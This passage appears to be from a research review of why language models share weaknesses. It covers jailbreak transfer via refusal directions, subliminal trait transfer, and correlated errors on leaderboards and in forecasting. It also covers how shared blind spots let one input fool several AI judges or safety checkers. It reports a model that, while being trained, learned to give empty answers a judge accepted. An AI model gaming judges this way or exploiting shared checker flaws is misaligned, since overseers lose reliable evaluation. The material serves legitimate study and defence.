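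Altered pictures are hard to treat as internal attacks because the attacker changes pixels, which are part of the input. The team proved that a change to the input must transfer perfectly between two networks that give the same answer to every input. Since the attacks failed to transfer, the combined models must respond differently to altered pictures, not just store the same information differently. The projector is a plausible reason, but the two-network example doesn't cover it.

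The later version also describes the mismatch as a natural defence. The defence would be fragile, because a developer who reused another company's projector could lose it without noticing. It also does nothing to stop text attacks.

### Pushing a model away from refusal

Angell's measure shows which models resemble each other, but not what a jailbreak does inside them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines this for suffixes, meaningless strings that an attacker adds to the end of a request. It uses the *refusal direction*, the difference between a model's average representation of harmful requests and its average representation of harmless ones. Earlier work had found that moving a representation along this direction makes the model refuse, and moving it the other way makes it comply.

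The researchers measured where a request's representation starts on a line from harmful to harmless, how far a suffix pushes it toward the harmless end (the *suffix push*), and how far the suffix moves it at right angles to that line (the *orthogonal shift*). They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests.

The table shows how the odds of success changed when each measurement increased by one standard deviation and the other two were at their average:

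| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance east at the start | × 0.28 | × 0.008 | × 0.25 | × 0.84 (not significant) | × 0.28 |
| Push west | × 21 | × 31 | × 37 | × 2.9 | × 3.8 |
| Shift north or south | × 1.3 | × 0.46 | × 0.76 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |

A stronger push made success more likely on all four models. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, raising success on some models and lowering it on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would work on both.

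Only the last column concerns transfer between models. The first four show whether a suffix developed for one request works on a different request to the same model. The team also tried suffixes from Qwen on Llama 3.2, but so few worked that none of the measurements had a significant effect. This is another case of attacks transferring better from a more resistant model to a weaker one than the reverse.

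These results are mostly correlational, but Ball and colleagues ran a small causal test by changing their search to favour suffixes with a stronger push. At the best of six settings, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but at the two strongest settings it fell below 1.4%. The increase supports their account, but it is small and depends on choosing the best setting after seeing the results.

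Saying that a suffix pushes a model away from refusal is also close to saying that the jailbreak worked. If the refusal direction reflects whether a model is about to refuse, we would expect a successful suffix to move the representation away from it. To explain transfer, we would need to know why the same meaningless string has this effect on two separately trained models. The measurements don't show why, but they give researchers something specific to compare between models.

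Other kinds of jailbreak may work differently. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) suggests that several kinds may share one internal mechanism. Angell doubts that refusal directions explain persona jailbreaks, which transferred best in his experiments.

### Are all models converging?

If similar representations help attacks transfer, it matters whether models' representations are becoming more alike. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that more capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even when they differ in architecture or training data, or when one handles text and the other images. Angell and his co-authors took their neighbour measure from Huh's paper, and in their final discussion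 they describe transferable jailbreaks as exploits of this shared representation.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger networks can score as more similar simply because they are larger. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the two models' representations were no longer paired by input. Any similarity that remained had to come from the measure, so they used it as a baseline.

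A widely used measure called *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) shows how large the problem can be. It compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs and runs from 0 to 1. For n inputs and two models that each represent an input with d completely random numbers, its standard form gives about

d / (d + n)

With 100 inputs and 3,000 random numbers for each, the formula gives 0.97, even though the representations are unrelated. Real representations are much less random, so the baseline is usually lower. Still, the formula is a reason to distrust some of Gupta's comparisons, which used CKA on 100 prompts and gave scores as high as 0.99 for models from separate developers.

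After the correction, most of the convergence on global measures such as CKA disappeared. Different models still had similar sets of neighbouring inputs, but the distances between neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the narrower hypothesis that networks are converging on the same local neighbourhoods. The criticism is less damaging to Angell's results than to the original hypothesis, because he measured similarity by counting neighbours.

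The surviving agreement also helps reconcile Angell's results with Gupta's. Rotating a representation leaves every prompt's neighbours unchanged, so two models could have a neighbour score of 1 even if internal attacks developed on one had almost no effect on the other. The rotation wouldn't affect text jailbreaks, because each model processes the text itself. Similar neighbours may therefore be relevant to ordinary jailbreaks, while internal attacks also need the two representations to have matching coordinates.

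*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) suggests that the rotation can sometimes be found. It compares models using coordinates based on how small internal changes affect the output. In one experiment, the researchers took an internal change that makes one language model favour a particular word, rotated it, and applied it to a model from another family. In the late layers, the rotated change favoured the intended word most, out of 2,500 candidates, about 97% to 99.5% of the time. Once the researchers had worked out how to line up the models, the agreement was much closer than the example of a random rotation would suggest.

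Single words are simpler than jailbreaks, but Chang and colleagues cite work that used a rotation to transfer refusal itself between architectures. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot usually has no access to its internal numbers, so the practical risk is greatest for open models. Convergence also doesn't mean jailbreaks will transfer more as models improve. Two models can interpret a request the same way, and even both classify it as harmful, but have learned very different rules about when to refuse.

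### What descendants inherit from a base model

Related models have both similar neighbours and similar internal numbers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on three different sets of examples and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 related models. Internal attacks that had failed between independent models transferred consistently between these related ones, often working as well on the target as on the source. The average cosine similarity between the models' internal numbers was above 0.9 for every related pair and below 0.05 for independent models.

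This controlled experiment shows that weaknesses can survive fine-tuning, though only light fine-tuning of at most 800 steps was tested. The models had both a common ancestor and similar representations, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a base model's internal numbers can help predict which jailbreaks will work on its descendants. Predictors trained on some descendants of a Llama 2 chat model were right about 75% of the time or more on a descendant not used in training. That result is correlational, but it means that someone with access to an open model has useful information about products built on it, even without seeing their weights.

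The experiment by Chang and colleagues also shows how specific the inheritance is. They correctly matched the two models built on each of their 75 base models, using only how often each jailbreak prompt worked. With a random 50 of the prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time. They were much less reliable, though far better than chance, at identifying only the collection of text a model had learned from, which they got right for 24 models out of 50.

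An attacker would also notice whether two models share a base or only their training text. When one type of jailbreak beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed only 2% of the time on a model with the same base, compared with 25% on a model trained separately on the same text.

These results are causal evidence about sharing a base model, since the researchers controlled which models shared what. Chang and colleagues also pretrained two more models, one that shared only its random starting weights with an earlier model and one that shared only the order of its training text. Neither kind of sharing made the models' weaknesses detectably more alike. Models inherit these weaknesses from the finished base model, after its training has settled into one of many possible solutions.

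Biologists studying the túngara frog have to infer an ancestor's preferences from its living descendants. Researchers can test a base model directly and train as many descendants from it as they can afford. Besides the small size of Chang's models, the main uncertainty is whether descendants keep what they inherit through the much longer training that leading chatbots receive after the base stage.

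### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model through data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained another model on the numbers, it also came to prefer owls, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. It worked when the two models shared a base model and mostly failed otherwise.

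A simplified model shows why the base model matters. Suppose a network has two internal values. Its liking for owls equals the first, and the digits it writes depend on the sum of both. Training this network, the teacher, to like owls raises the first value by 1 and so raises the sum by 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to produce the teacher's digits. Training raises each of the student's values by 0.5, the smallest change that gives the right sum, so its liking for owls also rises by 0.5.

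A student from a different base, in which liking for owls falls as the first value rises, makes the same change to match the digits but ends up liking owls 0.5 less. The digits carry information about the change inside the teacher, but that change only has the same effect in a student whose parts are connected in the same way. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, in a single small training step, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher moves towards it, whatever the training examples are about.

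Undesirable traits can spread this way too, so a developer who removes every harmful example from a teacher's outputs may still pass on some of the teacher's weaknesses, at least to a student with the same base model. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that there was good qualitative evidence for the effect, but nobody had systematically measured its size.

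Angell sees a resemblance between the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues described and his own experiments, where training on a teacher's harmless answers changed how a student responded to jailbreaks. But subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the change, because his students and teachers came from different model families. The answers were also ordinary text, which could teach a student a good deal about how the teacher interprets requests. Replacing them with sequences of numbers would show whether the meaning of the text was responsible.

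### Distillation between companies

Either similar representations or a common ancestor could make models from separate companies less independent than they appear. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks that July. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several reasons for the developers' progress.

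If the accusation is accurate, Angell's experiments suggest that some attacks may transfer more easily between these companies' models and American ones. But the accusation doesn't show that the models share weaknesses, and Angell distilled much smaller models and devoted nearly all of a student's final training to distillation. Traits that require a common base model would be less likely to spread, because companies that train on another firm's answers usually start from their own base model.

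It would also be hard to find out from the jailbreaks alone. Chang and colleagues could recognise models with a common base, but all the models they matched had received the same kind of safety training. Researchers would first have to show that the method still works after different companies have trained the models further, and then that it can tell whether a model was distilled from another or only learned from similar text.

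## Do different model families make the same mistakes?

Researchers can look for shared weaknesses in public test results as well as in jailbreaks. They give hundreds of models the same tests, and the results show which questions each model got wrong and which wrong answers it chose. If models from different companies have learned the same rules, they should often choose the same wrong answers.

Shared mistakes on ordinary questions are weak evidence about exploits, because nobody picked the questions to fool a model. An attacker searches for the rare inputs on which a model fails, and a test of ordinary questions may contain none of them. KataGo and Leela Zero almost never lose to people in normal games, so those games would not have revealed that a ring of stones can beat both. Two models can also make the same mistake for a reason that is little use to an attacker, such as neither having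 read about an obscure law.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions will both fail on only one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used a similar arrangement for signals around Gothenburg.

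In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

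The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

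In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates is unlikely to explain them. Some programmers remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds numbers.

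The experiment covered one small program, and supporters of N-version programming criticised it enough that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents ran on 23 models from several developers and wrote in Python, Rust or Pascal. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

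Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is big enough. The mistake matters only when the allowed radius falls between the two, so 200 random tests can easily miss it. The Python, Rust and Pascal groups each had joint failures on 419 inputs, which suggests that this one mistake caused nearly all of them.

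Several of the students' shared faults also involved geometry. This suggests that something about the problem itself leads to these faults, although the models may also have learned bad geometry from code that people wrote.

### How independent programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors share nothing. Imagine all the programs that people might have written for the same task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. If we pick a program at random, its chance of failing on a random input is the average of θ, written E[θ]. If we pick two programs separately, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, this gives

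P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate for independent failures. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure.

Suppose that 10% of inputs each have a 10% chance of making a program fail, and the rest have none. One program then fails on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

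θ might be high for some inputs because they are hard for anyone, or because most programmers learned the same wrong formula at school. The model doesn't include the cause, and the joint failures would look the same either way.

Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive at random from normal use, whereas an attacker chooses them. Two programs that fail together on one input in a billion are very safe in normal use, but an attacker who finds that input can submit it every time. Average performance on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to performance on the worst ones. Shared errors are still useful, because a wrong answer that many models give may reveal a cue they all respond to. Researchers would then have to isolate the cue and check that adding it to other questions makes the models fail.

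### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had four answer options per question, and most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard had ten. Whenever two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer. They then used a regression to estimate how much various things the models had in common added to this agreement:

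| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Chance rate | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Pairs above the chance rate | 97.5% | 100% |
| Added by having the same company | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Added by having the same architecture | no data | 0.08 |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.14 | 0.05 |

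On HELM, two accurate models from different companies agreed on their errors more than two average models from the same company did. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or architecture affected agreement more than accuracy did. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, both on HELM, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A common base model would be an obvious explanation.

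It is less obvious why accurate models agree more. Their representations may be converging, and Goel and colleagues also found, in a study of AI judges, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But the questions that good models still get wrong probably include more trick questions and more questions with wrong answer keys, and good models would tend to agree on both. Kim and colleagues accept that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and so attract better models.

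The chance rate also assumes all the wrong answers to a question are equally tempting. Suppose that on each four-option question, 75% of the models that err choose the same wrong answer and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that err independently would then agree about 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is almost exactly the figure for HELM. Some tests do seem to contain very tempting wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

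The agreement could still be harmful, because models may choose the same wrong answer when it contains a cue they all learned to trust, which is how a shared exploit would work. But the answer might also mislead any careful reader, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Twenty firms and one applicant

Kim and colleagues also simulated how similar judgments among models might affect job applicants. Twenty models rated 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. When the firms used the models, about 20% of applicants got none.

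The comparison with 0.3% treats every applicant as equally suitable. If all 20 firms correctly identified the best quarter, 75% of applicants would get no interview, and no firm would have made a mistake. The simulation therefore shows that the models rank people similarly, but not that they make the same errors.

The better evidence of shared errors comes from 450 pairs of résumés and jobs for which the researchers provided their own ratings. The differences between the models' ratings and the researchers' correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from the researchers' ratings, since an odd rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

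Applicants also care about which job they get, as well as whether every firm rejects them. In another version of the simulation, each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job. The applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The firms did worse because they were less likely to hire the best people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that sharing an algorithm raises the risk of being rejected by every firm, but they accept that several different algorithms carry more information than one if they are about equally good.

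### Shared flaws or hard questions?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzes the same two leaderboards with a different null model. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.

Their first experiment allowed for question difficulty. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that separates the ability of a pupil from the difficulty of a question. The probability that a model gets an item right is

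P(right) = Φ(a × s + d)

where s is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each answer option counted as a separate item, so the null model could also allow for tempting wrong answers.

Jo and colleagues estimated these numbers from the test results. They then subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and checked whether the remainders still correlated between models. When they assumed every question was equally difficult, the remainders correlated strongly, as in the earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Taken alone, this suggests that models fail together mainly because some questions are hard.

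The second experiment shows why that conclusion may be wrong. When Jo and colleagues fitted the null model to OpenAI's models alone, these appeared almost independent, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

They found the same pattern with 57 small models they trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. The forests looked independent when analysed alone, but not when analysed together with other kinds of model.

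This happens because the null model estimates each question's difficulty from the tested models' results. Suppose three related models all miss a question because they learned the same misleading rule. If the analysis includes no other models, the question looks almost impossible, so the null model predicts three failures and the models don't fall short of the prediction. If three unrelated models are added and get the question right, the predicted chance of success rises to about 0.5, and each related model falls short by that amount. If this happens on many questions, the three models' shortfalls will correlate, showing a dependence that an analysis of only related models can hide.

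Jo and colleagues also prove that a null model can account for any pattern of agreement if it gives each question enough hidden properties. Researchers therefore have to decide which causes of agreement to treat as unproblematic before they can call any agreement excessive.

To find out which explanation fits each leaderboard, Jo and colleagues let the models differ in two kinds of ability instead of one. On HELM, the second ability added little because the models still lined up by overall accuracy. They do not determine whether the HELM models are nearly independent or too similar for the method to detect dependence.

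The models on Hugging Face formed two clusters, which seemed to match their origins, such as developer and family, rather than the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the dependence among these models is real. Kim's regression supports this, since models with the same company or architecture agreed more than other models of similar accuracy. Question difficulty alone doesn't easily explain that difference, because every model answered the same questions.

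In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for tempting answers in another way. They studied 38 models on ten tests. For each pair of models, they set the chance rate from how often the other 36 gave matching wrong answers to each question. They then tried to predict which pairs would exceed that rate by comparing the models' replies to unrelated prompts. They compared replies by compressing them, because two replies with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately.

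The fewer such patterns two models had in common, the less often they gave the same wrong answer. This held on all ten tests after the researchers controlled for accuracy and for how similar the replies were in meaning. The association was modest, averaging −0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, but hard questions alone are unlikely to explain it because the replies came from different prompts.

Researchers could help settle the matter by measuring how difficult each question is for people, then checking whether models from different families still agree on wrong answers that people rarely choose. They would have to decide which people to test, since a question that is hard for a student may be easy for a lawyer.

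### Forecasts from three companies

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. Each model estimated the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the estimate minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

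Some of the answers may have leaked into the models' training data, because Spiro used 2025 models on questions that Metaculus had resolved as early as 2019. He flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Without these, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77, so this kind of leakage doesn't explain the result.

The way Spiro defined an error is a bigger problem. Suppose that events happen half the time, and two forecasters who know nothing choose numbers independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's choices have a variance of 0.04. Since the same outcome goes into both errors, they correlate at

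0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

This is higher than any of Spiro's three figures, although the forecasters share no knowledge or bias. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is fair only if those studies calculated errors the same way.

The evidence is stronger that the models err in the same direction. All three overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but did not test them. Correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would measure shared errors more cleanly, because the outcome is the same within each group.

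### The effective number of models

If several models make similar errors, combining their answers is less useful than their number suggests. Suppose N models have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. With M independent models, it would be σ²/M. Setting these equal gives the *effective number* of independent models:

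M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to study AI agents that bet against each other. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible answers, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Each question had two options and concerned a common misconception. Ten copies of a small Llama model reached the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy, and forty copies also did no better than one.

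In a comparison of four model families, errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten copies of one model would therefore count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent agents, while ten agents with the cross-family correlation would count as about 2.2. This count can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the error correlation, so no number of copies would count as more than about 1.5 independent agents.

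Studies of other tasks found similar numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software.

| | Answers combined | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, two-choice questions | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
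| Models from different families, the same questions | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Forecasts from three companies | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Rough estimates from different small models | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Classification of software packages | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |

Spiro gives 1.3 for his three models, but the formula gives 1.2. In the study of rough estimates, models from the same family were not clearly more correlated with each other than models from different families. A check of the answer key found that its mistakes were not the main source of the shared error.

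These correlations include the effect of question difficulty, so a low effective number doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. The effective number also describes the accuracy of an average, not the risk that all the models fail at once. In the Eckhardt–Lee example, the correlation between two programs is only 0.09, and ten programs have an effective number of 5.5. That makes them look fairly independent, yet any two of them fail together ten times as often as independent programs would. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a similar problem in a study of 67 models. On open-ended questions, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as calculations from pairwise correlations predicted.

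A lower correlation also helps less if each model makes many mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, the joint rate is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families made little consistent difference to how often two models accepted the same false claim. They used 15 open models and simple classifiers that take each model's internal numbers as input. The average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. When each model accepts 20% of false claims, those correlations give joint acceptance rates of 9.8% and 8.2%. The actual joint rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of classifier, they were 8.4% and 8.9%.

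### Does preference training make models agree?

Begin and colleagues argue that preference training is a major cause of the correlation in their markets. In this stage of training, a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The researchers compared the errors of copies of a model before this stage with those of copies afterwards:

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after |
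|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The Princeton result shows the largest increase but is the least reliable. Before preference training, the Princeton model was right only 54% of the time on two-choice questions, which is close to chance, and guesses don't correlate much. The Tulu models were more accurate initially, and their correlations still rose by 0.24 and 0.28.

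This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of the same model err together more often. But all three comparisons are between copies of one model, so they don't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

A model can become more consistent without becoming more like other models. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong. Its copies will err independently if it has a 30% chance of error on every question, but they will make identical errors if it always gets the same 30% wrong. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the average of θ is the same in both cases, but its variance is much larger in the second. Making a model choose its words less randomly has a similar effect. Without any extra training, the correlation between copies of Llama rose from 0.54 at a fairly random setting to 0.85 at a much less random one.

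Researchers could test the broader claim by measuring the correlation between a Llama model and a Qwen model before and after preference training, using one set of pairs trained on the same preferences and another set trained on different ones. If the correlation rose equally in both sets, greater consistency would be a likely reason. If it rose more in the pairs trained on the same preferences, the preference data would be making the families more alike.

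## What happens to systems that combine several models, and does variety protect them?

Many AI systems combine several models. One model may check another's work, or an action may go ahead only if several models approve it. How much this helps depends on whether the models miss the same things.

Suppose three checkers screen inputs, and each misses 5% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss 125 of every million bad inputs (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose each still misses 5%, but 4% of bad inputs get past all three because they learned the same flawed rule, and their other misses are independent. All three then miss about 40,000 of every million bad inputs, or 320 times as many.

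| How the system decides | Missed if independent | Missed with the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 5% | 5% |
| Block if at least two object | 0.73% | 4.03% |
| Block if any one objects | 0.0125% | 4.00% |

A fourth checker with the same rule would still miss the 4% of bad inputs that the rule lets through. One that lacked the rule and missed a random 5% of bad inputs would cut that 4% to 0.2%. Even if the shared rule let through only 0.1% of bad inputs, all three checkers would miss the same input about nine times as often as they would if their errors were independent. An attacker who has found the shared rule can get past all three checkers every time.

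Adding checkers also increases false alarms. If three independent checkers each wrongly block 5% of good inputs, and any one of them can block an input, together they block about 14% of good inputs.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

The checker is often a language model, called a judge, that marks other models' answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness they came across in one judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, while using it to train a model. They rewarded the model whenever the judge decided that the model's answer matched the correct one. The answers shrank to a few words that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct.

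The researchers then tried ten empty responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, single punctuation marks and short phrases that introduce an answer but don't give one. Each judge also received the question and the correct answer.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
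| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers added to its training | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models are now old, but the result is a clear case of transfer. The phrases emerged in training against one company's judge but also worked on judges from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

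The rule the judges share is less clear. Hiding the question from Qwen2.5 72B cut its error rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning. This may be because a judge that sees an arithmetic question works out the answer itself, finds that it matches the correct one, and approves its own work.

Whether a panel of judges would have helped depends on which models are in it. Zhao and colleagues report each judge's errors separately, but those rates limit how often several judges could have been fooled at once. On school arithmetic, one phrase fooled Qwen2.5 72B 90.8% of the time, Llama 3 70B 86.6% and Llama 3 8B 85.5%, so all three must have accepted it together at least 62.9% of the time. The same phrase fooled GPT-4o 53.6% of the time, GPT-o1 37.3% and Claude 6.4%, so a panel that required all three to agree would have accepted it at most 6.4% of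 the time. Claude did worse on olympiad problems, where it accepted a blank space 56% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-o1.

Asking one judge several times is a poor substitute for asking different judges. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason before answering and took the majority of five attempts. The average error fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the larger Qwen model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller one. The experiment introduced reasoning and voting together, so the reasoning may have caused the increase, but the voting did not correct it.

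Retraining worked much better. The researchers took 160,000 marked answers and added 20,000 that contained only the first sentence of a solution, all labelled wrong. None of the added sentences matched the ten test responses. The retrained judge agreed with human markers about as well as before, so it had not simply become stricter. But most of the improvement came from the ordinary marked answers, which alone reduced errors from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the added ones dealt with the rest, including the worst cases.

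### Judges that share the mistakes they mark

A judge can also fail without anyone trying to fool it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked 39 models' answers to thousands of hard questions without an answer key, and they gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

To measure resemblance, the researchers started from a simple formula:

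similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

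The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. This is partly because good models resemble good judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version with known answers (51% against 41%).

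The researchers compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, but the judges need not have that preference. Without an answer key, a judge relies mostly on what it has learned, so it will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself. This makes the finding less surprising, but it is still serious because a developer who uses one model to check another wants it to catch exactly those mistakes.

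A judge from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models on a public leaderboard only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason. However, their estimate of chance agreement assumes that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option, an assumption that inflated agreement in some of the leaderboard studies described earlier.

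Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy, below the smaller models' 79.2%, because the smaller ones had already been trained for the task. After training, the larger models reached 82.5%. They gained most on tasks where the larger and smaller models had made different mistakes.

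### Failures that pass from one agent to another

When agents exchange messages, an error in one can spread to others. Agents that are built alike can also fail together in the same way, and this makes the spread of errors worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks discusses both problems.

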